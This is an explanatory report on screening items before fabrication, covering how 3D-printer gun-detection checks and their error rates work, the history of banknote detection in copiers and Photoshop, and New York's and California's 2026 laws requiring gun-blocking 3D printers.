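# Screening Dangerous Objects, DNA, Images and AI Outputs Before They Are Made

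## How screening before fabrication works and how it is measured

Pre-fabrication screening means checking a file, an order or an output before a machine or service produces it, and stopping production if the item is found to be forbidden. Examples include a colour copier that will not reproduce banknotes and a company that compares each DNA order with the sequences of dangerous pathogens. Home 3D printing is the easiest example to follow because a design changes form several times before it becomes an object.

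### From file to object

Suppose someone wants to replace a broken cabinet bracket. They draw the part in design software, or download somebody else's drawing, and save it as a 3D model, a file that describes the object's surface. They then open the model in a slicer, software that cuts the shape into thin horizontal layers and writes the movements the printer must make to build each one. These instructions, in a language called G-code, go to the printer as a text file. The printer's firmware, the software inside the machine, reads the file line by line and controls the heaters and motors accordingly. A nozzle lays down melted plastic layer by layer until the bracket is complete.

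G-code files are long even for simple parts. *Print Blocking Won't Work* (2026), an article by the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation opposing mandatory checks in 3D printers, gives an example with 173,490 lines of G-code for a plain rectangular part with a few recesses and holes. Each line covers one small step, such as a move from one position to another while plastic flows, and no line describes the whole shape. A check that reads only the G-code has to reconstruct the object from these movements before it can assess the shape.

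GNET (2024), a research network on extremism and technology, names the slicer, the firmware and the plastic filament as points where the printing of a forbidden part could be stopped. The slicer is the most convenient because it holds the complete 3D model, so Columbia University's *An Adversarial Benchmark for Firearm Detection in 3D Printing*, a public test of gun-detection software, assumes the check happens there.

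The firmware comes later in the chain and is harder to bypass, but it has only the G-code. In *C3PO*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2018) used the G-code to draw flat images of the finished part from three directions before printing began. They did this by plotting the starting points of the nozzle's movements, which trace the object's outline. They also simulated a printer with three cameras that photograph the part as it grows. The camera version doesn't need G-code, but it can stop the job only after enough of the forbidden part has been printed to be recognised.

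### Exact matches, similarity matches and classifiers

The simplest screening rule is to block any item that exactly matches an entry on a blocklist, a stored collection of known forbidden items. The operator usually stores a hash of each item, a short fingerprint that a program computes from the file. Ofcom's *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022), a technical paper from the British communications regulator, explains that the hashes used for exact matching have an "avalanche effect", meaning that changing one character of a text or one pixel of an image produces a hash that bears no resemblance to the old one. Two equal hashes therefore almost certainly come from identical files, so false alarms are very rare. However, exact matching misses altered copies, such as the same picture at a different size or the same bracket with one corner rounded.

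Similarity matching loosens the rule. For images the usual tool is a perceptual hash, a fingerprint that stays nearly the same after small changes such as resizing. In Ofcom's simplified example, a program turns a picture grey, shrinks it, divides it into a five-by-five grid and averages the brightness within each square. A square gets one digit if it is brighter than the average of all the squares and another digit if it is darker, which gives a string of 25 ones and zeros. To compare two pictures, the program measures the distance between their strings, for instance as the share of digits that differ. In symbols, an item x matches a blocklist D if some hash h′ in D satisfies

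d(hash(x), h′) ≤ ε

where d is the distance and ε is the largest distance that the operator will accept as a match. Two strings that differ in 2 of their 25 digits lie 0.08 apart. With ε at 0.1 they match, and with ε at 0.05 they do not.

Approximate matching applies to more than pictures. *Approximate Matching*, a terminology guide by Breitinger, Guttman and colleagues from the US standards institute NIST, defines it as a way to find similarities between any two digital artifacts, including cases where one contains the other. For 3D shapes, a method from Columbia University computes a fingerprint from the way the surface would naturally vibrate, like the overtones of a bell. Turning, moving or rescaling the object leaves this fingerprint unchanged.

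A similarity match can recognise only resemblance to something already on the list. In Ofcom's example, two very different photographs of the same hamburger should not match, while two very similar photographs of different hamburgers may. A forbidden item that looks like nothing on the list will therefore get through, and a benign lookalike, meaning a harmless item that shares the features the fingerprint records, may be blocked.

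Developers train a classifier on examples of forbidden and harmless items, and it then scores each new item by how strongly it resembles the forbidden ones. Because it doesn't compare items against a list, it can in principle flag something that nobody has catalogued. How well this works in practice depends on the training examples. Columbia University tested two neural-network classifiers, one using points sampled across the surface of a 3D model and the other using pictures of the model from many angles. Both learned from a catalogue of known designs for one small gun part, and the university warns that they would miss a truly new design.

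Parts with different functions can also look alike. Weinberg (2026), who used to oversee trust and safety at a large 3D printing service, points out that a gun's safety switch closely resembles a door switch, and that even expensive engineering software cannot determine whether a spring belongs to a door, a shock absorber or a catapult. Weinberg concludes that no software yet exists that can tell gun parts in general from hinges, while Columbia University concludes that "the technology is there". They disagree less than these conclusions suggest, because the Columbia test concerns known designs of a single part, including disguised copies, whereas Weinberg is asking for software that can work out what an unfamiliar part is for. Recognising a known part in disguise looks feasible, but software cannot yet infer function from shape, which Columbia University lists among the problems still to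 solve.

### Who controls the check

The same detector can run on a supplier's server, in software that the device maker has locked, or in software that the device's owner can change. The difference is who can switch the detector off.

If the person with the broken bracket has no printer, they may send the model to a printing company, which can run the check on its own server. The customer has no access to the software, so if the company refuses the order, they can only take it to another company. The company can use as much computing power as it likes, keep its blocklist private and current, and ask an employee to review doubtful orders.

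A device maker can instead build the check into the product and try to stop the buyer from altering it. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2047* (2026), an analysis of a June draft of the state's bill on gun-blocking printers, describes two main designs. In the firmware design, the printer tests all incoming G-code before printing. In the slicer design, the slicer tests the model, and the printer accepts G-code only from that slicer. The final law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 2047* (2026), omits both definitions. According to EFF, a locked slicer would need cryptographic signatures so that the printer could reject any file the authorised slicer had not signed.

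EFF considers the firmware design impossible for many printers because their small processors cannot rebuild a 3D model from G-code. Columbia University reports that its shape and neural-network detectors took roughly 50 to 120 milliseconds per file, but it ran them on a laptop with the complete model available. This is good evidence that a check in the slicer is feasible, but it does not answer EFF's objection about the printer's own processor. The printer could send each file to a remote server, but this would send private designs outside the home, and Weinberg notes that desktop printers do not come with an internet connection by default.

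Screening is hard to enforce on an owner-controlled device, a machine whose owner has physical possession of it and can change or replace its software. Most desktop 3D printers run open-source software, which anyone can read, alter and share, so a single modified release could remove the check from every printer that installs it. Weinberg contrasts this with paper printers, which come from a fairly small number of companies that discourage modification. The distinction between locked and changeable software is not always clear, though, and Weinberg calls even closed 3D printers highly hackable.

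On such a device the quality of the detector may hardly matter, because a detector that catches 99.9% of forbidden files catches none once it no longer runs. EFF expects skilled users to find ways around a check and everyone else to follow their instructions. A detector on a supplier's server avoids this problem because the customer has no access to the software there.

### Error rates and thresholds

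Two rates describe how a check errs. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it wrongly flags, and the false-negative rate is the share of forbidden items that it misses. Ofcom's *Annex 1-3 Legal framework, impact assessment and glossary*, which gives the regulator's definitions for judging detection technology, also uses the word recall for the share of forbidden items that a check catches, which is one minus the false-negative rate. A false-positive rate of 1% means that the check flags 1% of the harmless items. The share of its alarms that are false can be very different.

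For a similarity match or a classifier, both rates depend on the threshold, the distance or score at which the operator chooses to flag an item. A looser threshold flags more forbidden items but also more harmless ones. Ofcom's *Draft guidance on appropriate proportion of human review*, which deals with intimate images shared without consent, therefore recommends more human review where a service has set its matcher to favour recall. A company can use a loose threshold if it has moderators to review what is flagged, but a home printer has no moderator, so a false alarm ends the job.

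Because the threshold is a choice, researchers often report a single figure that covers all thresholds. They plot the share of forbidden items caught against the false-positive rate at each threshold and measure the area under the curve, or AUC. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen forbidden item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 1.0 means the detector separates the two groups perfectly, and 0.5 is no better than chance. Exact hashing scored 0.50 in the Columbia test, where most of the forbidden files were altered copies.

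The AUC is useful for comparing detectors but much less useful for deciding whether to install one, because an operator has to pick a single threshold and accept the error rates there. For real use, Columbia University suggests a false-positive rate below 0.01% (one in 10,000) and a false-negative rate below 0.1%. Its test set held 1,000 harmless models, which is too few to establish that false-positive rate. A detector that raises no false alarms on 1,000 harmless files could still have an actual false-positive rate of about 0.3% (the upper end of a 95% confidence range), thirty times the target. Supporting the target would take about 30,000 harmless files with no false alarms. Columbia University says it would need datasets 10 to 100 times larger.

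### How much a flag is worth

The person with the blocked bracket would want to know how likely a flagged item is to be forbidden, but none of these rates measures that. The check's precision does, because it is the share of flagged items that are in fact forbidden. Precision depends partly on the base rate, which is the share of all checked items that are forbidden. The base rate is not a property of the detector.

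Let s be the share of forbidden items that the check catches, f the false-positive rate and b the base rate. Out of N items, b·N are forbidden, and the check correctly flags s·b·N of them. The other (1 − b)·N are harmless, and the check wrongly flags f·(1 − b)·N of those. Divide the correct flags by all the flags, and N cancels:

precision = s·b / (s·b + f·(1 − b))

Suppose a group of printers receives 100,000 jobs, of which 10 are for forbidden parts, so b is 0.0001. The detector catches 90% of forbidden parts and has a false-positive rate of 1%. It therefore blocks 9 of the 10 forbidden jobs, along with about 1,000 of the 99,990 harmless ones. Only 9 of the roughly 1,009 blocked jobs are forbidden, a precision of about 0.9%. Accuracy, which Ofcom defines as the share of all decisions that are correct, doesn't reflect this low precision. It is about 99% for this detector and would be 99.99%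 for a check that never flagged anything.

If the false-positive rate falls to 0.01%, the upper limit of Columbia University's target, the false alarms fall to about 10 and precision rises to 47%, so a flag is still slightly more likely to be wrong than right. Rearranging the formula shows that precision exceeds one half only when f is smaller than s·b / (1 − b), which is very nearly s·b for rare items. If one job in 10,000 is forbidden, most flags are correct only when the false-positive rate is lower than one in 10,000.

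The formula includes only jobs that go through the check. Suppose the people behind 8 of the 10 forbidden jobs remove the check from their printers and everyone else keeps it. With the original false-positive rate of 1%, the detector now stops about 2 of the 10 forbidden parts and still blocks about 1,000 harmless jobs. Precision drops below 0.2%, although the detector is unchanged. People who want forbidden parts have the strongest reason to remove a check, so on owner-controlled devices harmless jobs are likely to make up an even larger share of the jobs it stops.

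Screening of this kind is already in use or has been proposed by lawmakers or engineers in several settings: banknote detection in copiers and image software, gun-part detection in 3D printers, the screening of DNA orders and of benchtop synthesisers (machines that make DNA in the user's own laboratory), the matching of illegal images on servers and phones, and filters on AI models that people run on their own hardware. Each raises the same questions about how often the check errs, which harmless things it confuses with forbidden ones, and how it fails.

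## Banknote detection in copiers, printers and image software

Banknote detection is the oldest of these systems, and central banks developed it because colour copiers were becoming cheap and common. The US National Research Council's *Counterfeit Deterrent Features* (1993) predicted that more than 2 million new colour copiers and printers would reach users in the United States in 1995. It also predicted "occasional, casual counterfeiting" by people who had never run a printing press. In January 1993 the central banks of the G10, a group of large industrial economies, set up a study group to look for ways to make the machines unable to copy money.

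Officials said little publicly about the work. Much of what outsiders know comes from documents that the Bureau of Engraving and Printing, which prints American banknotes, released in December 2008 after EFF filed freedom-of-information requests.

### The pattern of circles

In a progress report to Federal Reserve chairman Alan Greenspan, the study group's chairman, Armand (1995), described two ways for a copier to recognise a note. Central banks could print a "common mark" on their notes for copiers to look for, or add special fibres to the paper for copiers to detect with microwaves. The group wanted both, because two very different systems would be harder for a counterfeiter to defeat by trial and error. The Japanese copier makers resisted the fibres, partly because they had no experience of using microwaves in copiers.

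Omron, a Japanese electronics company, voluntarily developed the mark for a trade association whose members then made all the world's colour copiers. Stone (1998), an official at the Bureau of Engraving and Printing, reported that the association had agreed to put detectors in every line of colour laser copiers that started production after 1 January 1997. Countries outside the study group could license a second version of the mark, and eight had done so by then.

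The central banks did not tell the public what the mark looked like. Kuhn (2002), a Cambridge computer scientist, described it in *The EURion Constellation* as five circles, each a millimetre across, usually yellow but sometimes green or orange. According to Kuhn, the copier first looks for circles of that size and then tests whether they form the right arrangement. Banknote designers can work the circles into the artwork. On the American $20 note, they are the zeros of the small yellow "20"s scattered across the background.

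Detecting the mark is much easier than recognising a banknote, because the copier doesn't have to identify the portrait or currency, or store a blocklist of notes. One detector covers every currency that carries the mark, and a central bank can issue a new design without anyone having to update existing copiers.

### The software for computers and home printers

Armand already thought that scanners linked to personal computers were potentially a greater threat than copiers. The study group therefore hired Digimarc, an American company that specialised in digital watermarks, which are slight variations in an image that people hardly notice but software can read as data. Digimarc explained at a meeting in June 1998 that a check could act when someone scanned a note, opened the image file or printed it, according to minutes that the Bank for International Settlements sent to the members (BIS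 1998). The G10 governors authorised a system for personal computers in May 2000 (BIS, *Press release by the Chairman of the Governors*, 2000).

The result was the Counterfeit Deterrence System (CDS). The organisation behind it, now called the Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group (CBCDG), has grown from 27 members in 2004 to 36 central banks and note printing authorities today.

The group gave its detection code to the industry free of charge, and Adobe first included it in Photoshop CS, released in October 2003, according to Route Fifty's *Federal Reserve fights digital counterfeiters* (2004). Jasc's Paint Shop Pro had the same kind of check. CBS News reported that a graphics program from Ulead also blocked currency, but that Microsoft had not built the technology into Windows. All the major inkjet printer makers took part, according to *CDS* (2008), a confidential draft of official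 answers to likely questions. Its wording dates from 2003 or earlier, when officials counted millions of protected devices in use and expected tens of millions by the end of 2003. The central banks have since extended Digimarc's contract for the system to the end of 2029, according to Currency News, a trade publication.

Photoshop shows an error message instead of opening a detailed picture of a protected note. One version reads "This application does not support the editing of banknote images" and directs the user to rulesforuse.org, a CBCDG website about the law on reproducing money. The central banks say the software cannot track what people do with their computers.

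The most detailed independent study of the software is *Software Detection of Currency* by another Cambridge researcher, Murdoch (2004), who generated many altered images of notes and recorded which ones the programs blocked. On the photocopier Murdoch tested, the five circles were necessary and sufficient to stop a copy. The software, however, accepted one image of a £10 note that contained every known instance of the circles, and blocked another even after Murdoch had blanked them out. Photoshop and Paint Shop Pro made the same decisions on borderline images, which suggested that they used the same code. Murdoch found the letters DMRC, Digimarc's stock-market symbol, inside that code.

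Murdoch also noticed that ordinary pictures opened quickly and unaltered banknotes triggered the message quickly, while borderline images took several seconds longer. The program probably scores each image with a quick test, then runs a slower and presumably more accurate test only if the score is neither clearly high nor clearly low. Some square crops covering less than 2% of a scanned £20 note were enough to trigger the message.

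### Why the central banks kept it secret

According to Armand's report, people might be able to get round the common mark if its function became publicly known. For the later software, printer makers agreed not to release details of the technology or of their plans to install it, according to a January 2004 draft statement from Foster (2004), a Federal Reserve official. Adobe and Jasc told users that they had no access to the source code themselves.

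The secrecy did not last in either case. Kuhn published the circle pattern about five years after the first copiers with detectors went into production, and Photoshop users noticed the detection software within three months. Adobe's product manager, Kevin Connor, then emailed the Bank of Canada with the subject line "Cat's out of the bag" (forwarded in Foster, 2004). Central banks still kept printing the circles and paying for the watermark. That makes sense if the main aim is to stop people who would copy a note on impulse, since few of them will study how the detector works.

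The officials described their aim in much the same way. In another exchange that Foster (2004) passed on, Richard Wall of the Bank of Canada told Connor that it was "not the intention of the CDS to be a perfect barrier". Wall said it was meant to deter casual or inadvertent copying, and he attributed its weaknesses to compromises made to disturb users as little as possible. Murdoch thought the detector inside a program would probably be fairly easy to disable, which matters less for a system meant to deter casual copying than for one meant to stop professionals.

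### Evidence that it reduces counterfeiting

The public evidence that the CDS reduces counterfeiting is weak. In CBCDG's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the central banks say that overall levels of counterfeit currency remain low and that the CDS is one layer of protection among several. They give no count of digitally produced counterfeits and no estimate of how many the system has prevented. BIS's 2004 announcement, *Central banks and technology industry join to combat banknote counterfeiting*, reports that several leading manufacturers had adopted the system, but adoption doesn't show that it works. Neither document contains a controlled comparison, such as counterfeiting rates in similar places with and without the detectors.

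The detectors' effect on counterfeiting would be hard to measure because they spread gradually, as people replaced their equipment, while central banks were redesigning their notes and teaching the public to check them. A fall in inkjet forgeries could have come from any of these changes. A rise would not prove that the detectors had failed, either. Murdoch (2006), in *Software detection of banknote images*, wrote that small-scale counterfeiting operations had increased as home equipment improved, but they might have increased more without the software.

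Copier makers had also developed a system that let police trace a forgery to the particular machine that produced it, and the papers from the 1990s contain better evidence for this measure. Stone reported that it had helped a number of police forces solve crimes or convict counterfeiters.

The detectors are best placed to prevent forgeries such as the typical inkjet counterfeit, which is fairly easy to detect if a person properly examines it for security features (Bureau of Engraving and Printing, 2009). The detectors could still be worthwhile, because shopkeepers often don't look closely and nobody reimburses them for a false note. But their record shows only that manufacturers can install such a check on a very large scale with few complaints, not how much crime it prevents.

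### False alarms and lawful copies

Murdoch could not produce any false positives. This was partly because of Adobe, which said it had rejected earlier versions of the code because they flagged too many harmless images.

If one picture in 100,000 shows money, even a false-positive rate of 0.01% would produce about ten false alarms for every correct detection. The watermark makes a much lower rate possible. According to the 1998 minutes, false identification seemed very unlikely because the mark contained digital information. A 30-bit code, for example, would match random data about once in a billion tries.

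Most of the software's errors are missed banknotes. Murdoch concluded that its designers had tuned it to miss notes rather than block harmless pictures. It also ignores money that carries no watermark. A Network World writer, quoted in *Anti-Counterfeiting Software* (2004) in the collectors' newsletter The E-Sylum, found that Photoshop recognised the new $20 note, two euro notes, three Canadian notes and the English £20. It did not recognise $1, $10, $50 or $100 notes, or the old $20.

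Users complain mostly about correct detections. In The Register's *Adobe anti-counterfeiting code trips up kosher users* (2004), a designer said that Photoshop blocked images of banknotes that the Bank of England had given written permission to reproduce. In *Does Photoshop secretly scan your images?* (2018), a thread on Adobe's user forum, a customer could not open a picture downloaded from Adobe's own stock library. In *Photoshop refuses to open an image that shows money in it* (2025), another customer could not open a photo of a receipt and some cash. The software correctly detected money in these pictures, but it could not determine whether the user had permission or whether the picture would be useless to a counterfeiter. Connor raised this problem in 2004, arguing that the software should block only images of a reasonable size that show the note more or less face on.

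The central banks' answer was to supply images that the software would open. Adobe directs customers to rulesforuse.org, which lists national rules and, where they exist, sources of lawful images. According to Wall's email, arrangements varied in 2004. The Bank of Canada was preparing a set of pictures for graphic artists, and the European Central Bank planned to offer unmarked images to registered professionals on a restricted website. The Swiss National Bank would provide images if needed, while Japanese law essentially prohibited the use of banknote images. Because the permission is attached to the image, Photoshop doesn't have to check who the user is. An artist who wants to scan their own banknote is still blocked, even where the law allows it.

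### The argument from marked targets

Banknote detection was easier than most screening for several reasons. There are few banknote designs, and each stays the same for years. The issuer controls the design, so it can add a mark just to make the note easy to detect. Few people have a lawful reason to print realistic money, so blocking it does little harm. When the work began, the central banks could reach every maker of colour copiers through a single trade association.

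Companies adopted the detectors voluntarily, which was unusual. According to experts cited in CRN's *Adobe Quietly Incorporated Government-Developed Anti-counterfeit Measures*, the American technology industry had rarely agreed to put outside code into its products at governments' request. But the companies had reason to expect laws if they refused. Armand's report raised the possibility of legislation to stop imports of copiers and scanners without adequate detectors, and the CBCDG has since said that a number of countries are considering import restrictions. Adobe was still free to reject versions with too many false alarms, whereas a company that must install a detector by law may have less power to insist on a better one.

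According to Weinberg, people who want 3D printers to block gun parts, as legislation in New York and California envisages, often cite banknote detection as a successful model. *Lawmakers vs Logic*, an article in the 3D-printing magazine All3DP, points out that currency detection "was never aimed at criminals". Gun detection might likewise do some good by deterring a curious teenager, even if a determined gun maker gets round it. This is a fair reply to anyone who rejects gun detection merely because skilled people can evade it.

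Making 3D printers as closed to modification as paper printers would not help them recognise a gun part. EFF points out that copiers block "a very specific and static design", whereas the proposed bans cover a whole category of objects defined by what they do. No central issuer controls gun designs, and the people who share them have no reason to add a mark that would make a printer stop. The detector therefore has to judge by shape, and harmless objects can be shaped like gun parts. In an Associated Press report on the New York law, Lieb (2026) cites an EFF official's example of an S-shaped wall hanger that might resemble a part for turning a semiautomatic weapon into a machine gun.

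## New York and California laws on gun-blocking 3D printers

In 2026 New York and then California passed laws that would require new 3D printers to block the printing of guns. New York's was the first of its kind in the United States. Neither law restricts sales yet, and neither will unless experts first conclude that the blocking technology is feasible.

### The guns the laws are aimed at

Both laws respond to "ghost guns", firearms without serial numbers, which police find hard to trace. People assemble them from kits, cut the parts from metal with computer-controlled machines, or print them. Most "3D-printed guns" are only partly printed. Fabbaloo, a 3D printing trade publication, explains in *New York's New 3D Printing Legislation Raises Questions About Feasibility* (2026) that the printed piece is the one that would normally carry the serial number. Some people also print conversion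 devices, small parts that turn a semiautomatic weapon into a machine gun.

Police reported nearly 27,500 privately made guns recovered in crimes to federal authorities in 2023, up from about 1,600 in 2017. Lieb notes that the federal report does not specify how many of them were made with 3D printers. California's figures do not specify this either. In its analysis of the June draft of AB 2047, the California Senate Public Safety Committee (2026) cites a state report of three ghost guns recovered in 2013 and nearly 11,000 in 2021, when they made up 18.5% of all reported crime guns. Recoveries fell by 23% between 2021 and 2023.

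The only figure for printed guns alone comes from Everytown for Gun Safety, the gun-control group that sponsored the California bill. Everytown found that recoveries of printed guns rose by 1,000%, or about elevenfold, between 2020 and 2024. Neither Senate committee's analysis gives the underlying counts, and the 2020 count may have been small. The rise is compatible with the fall in California's total because the state restricted gun kits and unfinished parts in 2022, so kits could have declined while printing grew.

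Reports of individual seizures also mix categories. Everytown's *LEADING THE WAY* (2026) mentions about 100 conversion devices seized in Madera County, some homemade and some illegally bought. New York may soon have better data. *As California Debates AB 2047, New York's Law Targeting 3D Printed Guns*, from the trade site 3DPrint.com, says the state's new law also requires police to report recovered printed firearms to the state.

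### New York's law

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the New York law on 27 May 2026 as part of the state budget. Its main technical requirements are in section 837-aa of the Executive Law, published in the New York State Senate's *Firearm prevention technology requirements for three-dimensional printers* (2026). The section bars a printer from starting any job until a detection algorithm has determined that the file would not produce a firearm or an illegal firearm part. A printer that could not run the check, perhaps because a remote server was down, would presumably have to refuse harmless jobs too.

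Illegal parts include unfinished frames and receivers (the parts that house a gun's firing mechanism), major firearm components, and any part "designed and intended" for converting a semiautomatic weapon into a machine gun. Software can examine the design, but the file does not record what its owner intends to do with the part.

The law defines a printer as any machine that can build an object from a digital file by adding material, or any machine that can make three-dimensional changes to an object by removing material. The second category includes computer-controlled milling machines. EFF noted of the April version of the proposal that these machines often cost tens of thousands of dollars and that car, aircraft and medical manufacturers use them. The enacted law still has no exemption for industry.

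New York's criminal justice division, its Department of State and the State University of New York must convene a working group within ninety days of the section's effective date. The members must include experts in 3D printing, AI, digital security, gun regulation and product safety. Within a year of convening, they must recommend minimum performance standards for the detection algorithms and safeguards against circumvention. The division then has nine months to issue rules.

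If the working group finds that blocking is not technologically feasible, it reports this, and the division need not issue rules until the group changes its finding. The law sets no test for feasibility and no acceptable error rate, so two groups could reach different answers from the same test results if one counted any useful reduction in printed guns as success and the other expected the software to recognise unfamiliar parts. EFF objected that independent experts could at best pause the process until a new vendor offered a new product.

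If the ninety days are counted from the signing, the state should have convened the group by 25 August 2026. As of early December, there appear to be no public reports that the group has met and no published recommendations from it.

The division may also build a library of gun files, including scans of seized weapons, and share it with printer makers, software vendors and other experts. The library would serve as a blocklist for similarity matching and as training data for classifiers. Because it would also be a large collection of gun designs, the law requires the division to prevent misuse and to prohibit recipients from passing the files on.

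*Three-dimensional printers* (New York State Senate, 2026), a separate section of the General Business Law, bans the sale or delivery in the state of printers without blocking technology, starting one year after the rules appear. The attorney general can ask a court to stop violations, and people harmed by them can sue. Firms that meet the state's definition of a gun industry member also face a civil penalty of $5,000 per product. The only exempt buyers are those with a state gunsmith licence, a federal firearms licence and written authorisation from the attorney general.

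The enacted budget bill, the New York State Assembly's *S. 9005--C A. 10005--C* (2026), also makes it a misdemeanour to knowingly distribute gun files to someone without both licences, or to possess them with intent to make an illegal gun. The April proposal would have made these offences felonies, and EFF warned that it could expose journalists and researchers to prosecution. The final text partly addresses this concern by protecting senders who reasonably believe that the recipient will not use the file illegally.

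### California's law

Governor Gavin Newsom approved AB 2047 on 26 September 2026. The enrolled text, reproduced by GovBuddy, leaves the first step to ASTM International, a private organisation that publishes technical standards for many industries. By 1 July 2027 the California Department of Justice must begin checking every quarter whether ASTM has published a standard for gun-blocking technology in 3D printers.

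The department can proceed only if a standard is published and the department determines that the standard demonstrates that blocking is technologically feasible. The second condition gives the department an independent reason not to proceed, but Everytown's summary of the bill and the official digest printed above the bill's text both omit it.

If both conditions hold, the department has up to 24 months to publish guidance or regulations with minimum performance standards. It may adopt all or part of the ASTM standard, add its own requirements, or draw on another state's rules. New York's rules could therefore influence California's, but they cannot start California's process. One year after the department publishes, it becomes illegal to sell a 3D printer in California without blocking technology that meets the standards.

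If ASTM has published nothing by 1 July 2029, the department no longer has to check. The law would then probably never activate, and the trade press concluded that it would not. But the text does not repeal the law or expressly forbid a later determination.

The law exempts printers used only to make props for the entertainment industry, and lets the department add exceptions that fit the law's purpose. It also protects people from an existing law on distributing gun files if they share the files solely to develop and test blocking technology. California's gun laws distinguish milling machines from 3D printers, so AB 2047 appears narrower than New York's law in this respect.

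### When sales could be restricted

Most of the periods in both timetables are maximums. The only fixed wait is the final year, between the rules and the sales restriction. In theory, either state could restrict sales in 2028 if its experts and officials worked very fast.

A more realistic estimate for California depends on when ASTM publishes its standard. In June 2026, Senate staff had information that this would happen only a few months before September 2028. Even if the department adopted the standard immediately, which is unlikely because it must consult first, the restriction could not begin before about mid-2029. The table gives the main possibilities and assumes that New York's section took effect on signing. If the New York law instead took effect later in the summer, as 3DPrint.com expected, its dates would be up to about three months later.

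| Case | Standard or recommendations | Rules | Sales restricted from |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, with every step taking the full time allowed | August 2027 | May 2028 | May 2029 |
| California, with a standard in mid-2028 and immediate guidance | Mid-2028 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2029 |
| California, with a standard in mid-2028 and guidance after 24 months | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Mid-2031 |
| California, with a standard just before the cut-off and guidance after 24 months | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 | Mid-2032 |

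The ASTM date may also slip, since staff reported it when the bill still had a September 2028 deadline.

### What California dropped

The June draft, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee described it, was much more specific. It would have required the department to publish performance standards by September 2028, including acceptable false-positive and false-negative rates, but would have barred it from requiring a false-negative rate of zero. Algorithms would at least have had to recognise gun files commonly shared online and modified versions of them, and be updated regularly. Developers would also have had to test how often people could evade the check.

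Manufacturers would have had to submit an attestation for each model by March 2029, confirming that they had installed and tested the technology. The state would have published a list of compliant printers. The sales ban would have begun on 1 December 2029, with civil penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. Anyone who knowingly disabled the check with intent to make guns would have committed a misdemeanour.

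None of this is in the final law. Successive CalMatters digests suggest that legislators removed the circumvention crime in early July and the detailed standards in August. The final text makes non-compliant sales unlawful but specifies no penalty for them. It allows but does not require the department to introduce self-certification. Regulators must also decide what error rates are acceptable, whether the check runs in the slicer or the firmware, whether designs may leave the owner's computer, and how open-source printers can comply.

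The amendments removed the June draft's exemptions for aerospace, biomedical, automotive and engineering companies. Fabbaloo's *California's AB 2047 3D Printer Bill Is Weakened* (2026) therefore warned that the bill now covered industrial machines. They also dropped the exemption for state-licensed gun manufacturers. Unless the department restores it, those manufacturers could not buy new printers capable of printing guns.

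The committee papers support a practical explanation for waiting for an outside standard. Public Safety Committee staff could not find any existing performance standards for gun-detection algorithms, and they doubted that the department had the technical capacity to write its own. Fabbaloo's editor, Kerry Stevenson, speculated more cynically that senators knew the bill could not work and wanted ASTM to take the blame for its failure.

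### Prevention, evasion and cost

California already allows only state-licensed manufacturers to print guns. David Tobin of the Community Manufacturing Initiative, which opposes AB 2047, therefore argues that the state should enforce existing laws rather than regulate everyone who owns a printer. Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the bill's author, and Everytown want to prevent the guns from being made. The California Police Chiefs Association wrote in its letter of support that criminal enforcement comes after someone has produced a gun and potentially used it in a crime. This is a good reason to check at the printer, provided the check stops people who would otherwise print guns.

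Everytown's examples suggest that the check would deter some people from printing guns. Several involve teenagers too young to buy the guns they were printing, the group that a printer's refusal is most likely to deter. Others involve people running workshops, such as a 22-year-old in Santa Rosa from whom police seized more than 165 guns and three 3D printers. Someone producing guns on that scale has a strong reason to find a printer without the check. Such printers will remain common for years, because both laws restrict sales and don't apply to printers that people already own.

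EFF and the California Rifle & Pistol Association both argue that criminals will alter their files or use unblocked machines, while law-abiding people put up with the restrictions. Barros Farrar, in *"Blueprint Blocking" is New York's New Battleground Against Ghost Guns*, describes supporters as betting that friction will discourage most would-be makers. Banknote detectors rely on the same assumption, and there is little evidence that they succeed either. Manhattan District Attorney Alvin Bragg is more optimistic, saying in ABC7 New York's *New law for New York aims to stop 3D printed ghost guns* (2026) that the measure could be "a complete game changer". Nobody has yet tested that prediction on printers in ordinary use.

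Companies and trade groups disagree about whether detection is possible. Physna, which develops software for searching 3D shapes and would be well placed to sell it for this purpose, told the Associated Press that the technique was mature and ready to apply to this problem. Bill Decker, who chairs the Association of 3D Printing, said that his group supported the legislation but that "it's not going to work", and called the legislation more of a political statement. Fabbaloo objects that a gun barrel and a harmless tube can have the same geometry. Both final laws, like California's June draft, cover any file that would produce a gun, so they go beyond catching known designs, which supporters could argue would be worth doing on its own.

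Fabbaloo argues that small printer makers could not afford to develop a detector and that open-source designs might become unsaleable in New York. It acknowledges that makers could buy the check as a service from another company, but customers might then pay for each print. The central banks avoided this problem with banknotes by giving away their detection code. New York has authorised a shared library of gun files, which would reduce development costs, but neither state has promised a free detector.

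Some prosecutors want manufacturers to act before the rules are in place. Fabbaloo's *US Prosecutors Call on Bambu Lab, Creality, and Flashforge* (2026) reports that Prosecutors Against Gun Violence has written to Bambu Lab, Creality and Flashforge, all large manufacturers, asking them to adopt blocking technology.

### Privacy and control of the printer

A coalition of technology and civil-rights groups told the Public Safety Committee that manufacturers would have to check designs on remote servers, which would let the manufacturers monitor every print. A slicer on the owner's computer could check them instead, but neither law requires a local check or limits what a manufacturer may do with the designs it receives.

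The coalition also feared that the same system would later block politically sensitive objects or patented spare parts. Barros Farrar mentions the whistles that protesters printed for demonstrations against US immigration enforcement as one possible target, but notes that there are no current plans to expand the blocking beyond guns. Lawmakers would have to pass new legislation to require such blocking, though a manufacturer might not need a new law to introduce it. A printer that accepts files only from its maker's software would make it easier for the maker to exclude competing products.

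EFF expects manufacturers to build one version for New York and sell it everywhere, which would extend the laws' effect well beyond the two states. According to Everytown's count, eleven states generally prohibit 3D-printed guns and six more require serial numbers on them. In most of the other states, a gun-blocking printer might stop someone from making a gun that state law allows.

### Gun rights and free speech

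The National Rifle Association calls homemade guns a tradition as old as the republic and argues that the measures restrict only responsible people. The California Rifle & Pistol Association says AB 2047 raises serious concerns under *Bruen*, a 2022 Supreme Court decision. That decision requires the government to show that a gun regulation is consistent with the nation's historical tradition if the Second Amendment's text covers the regulated conduct.

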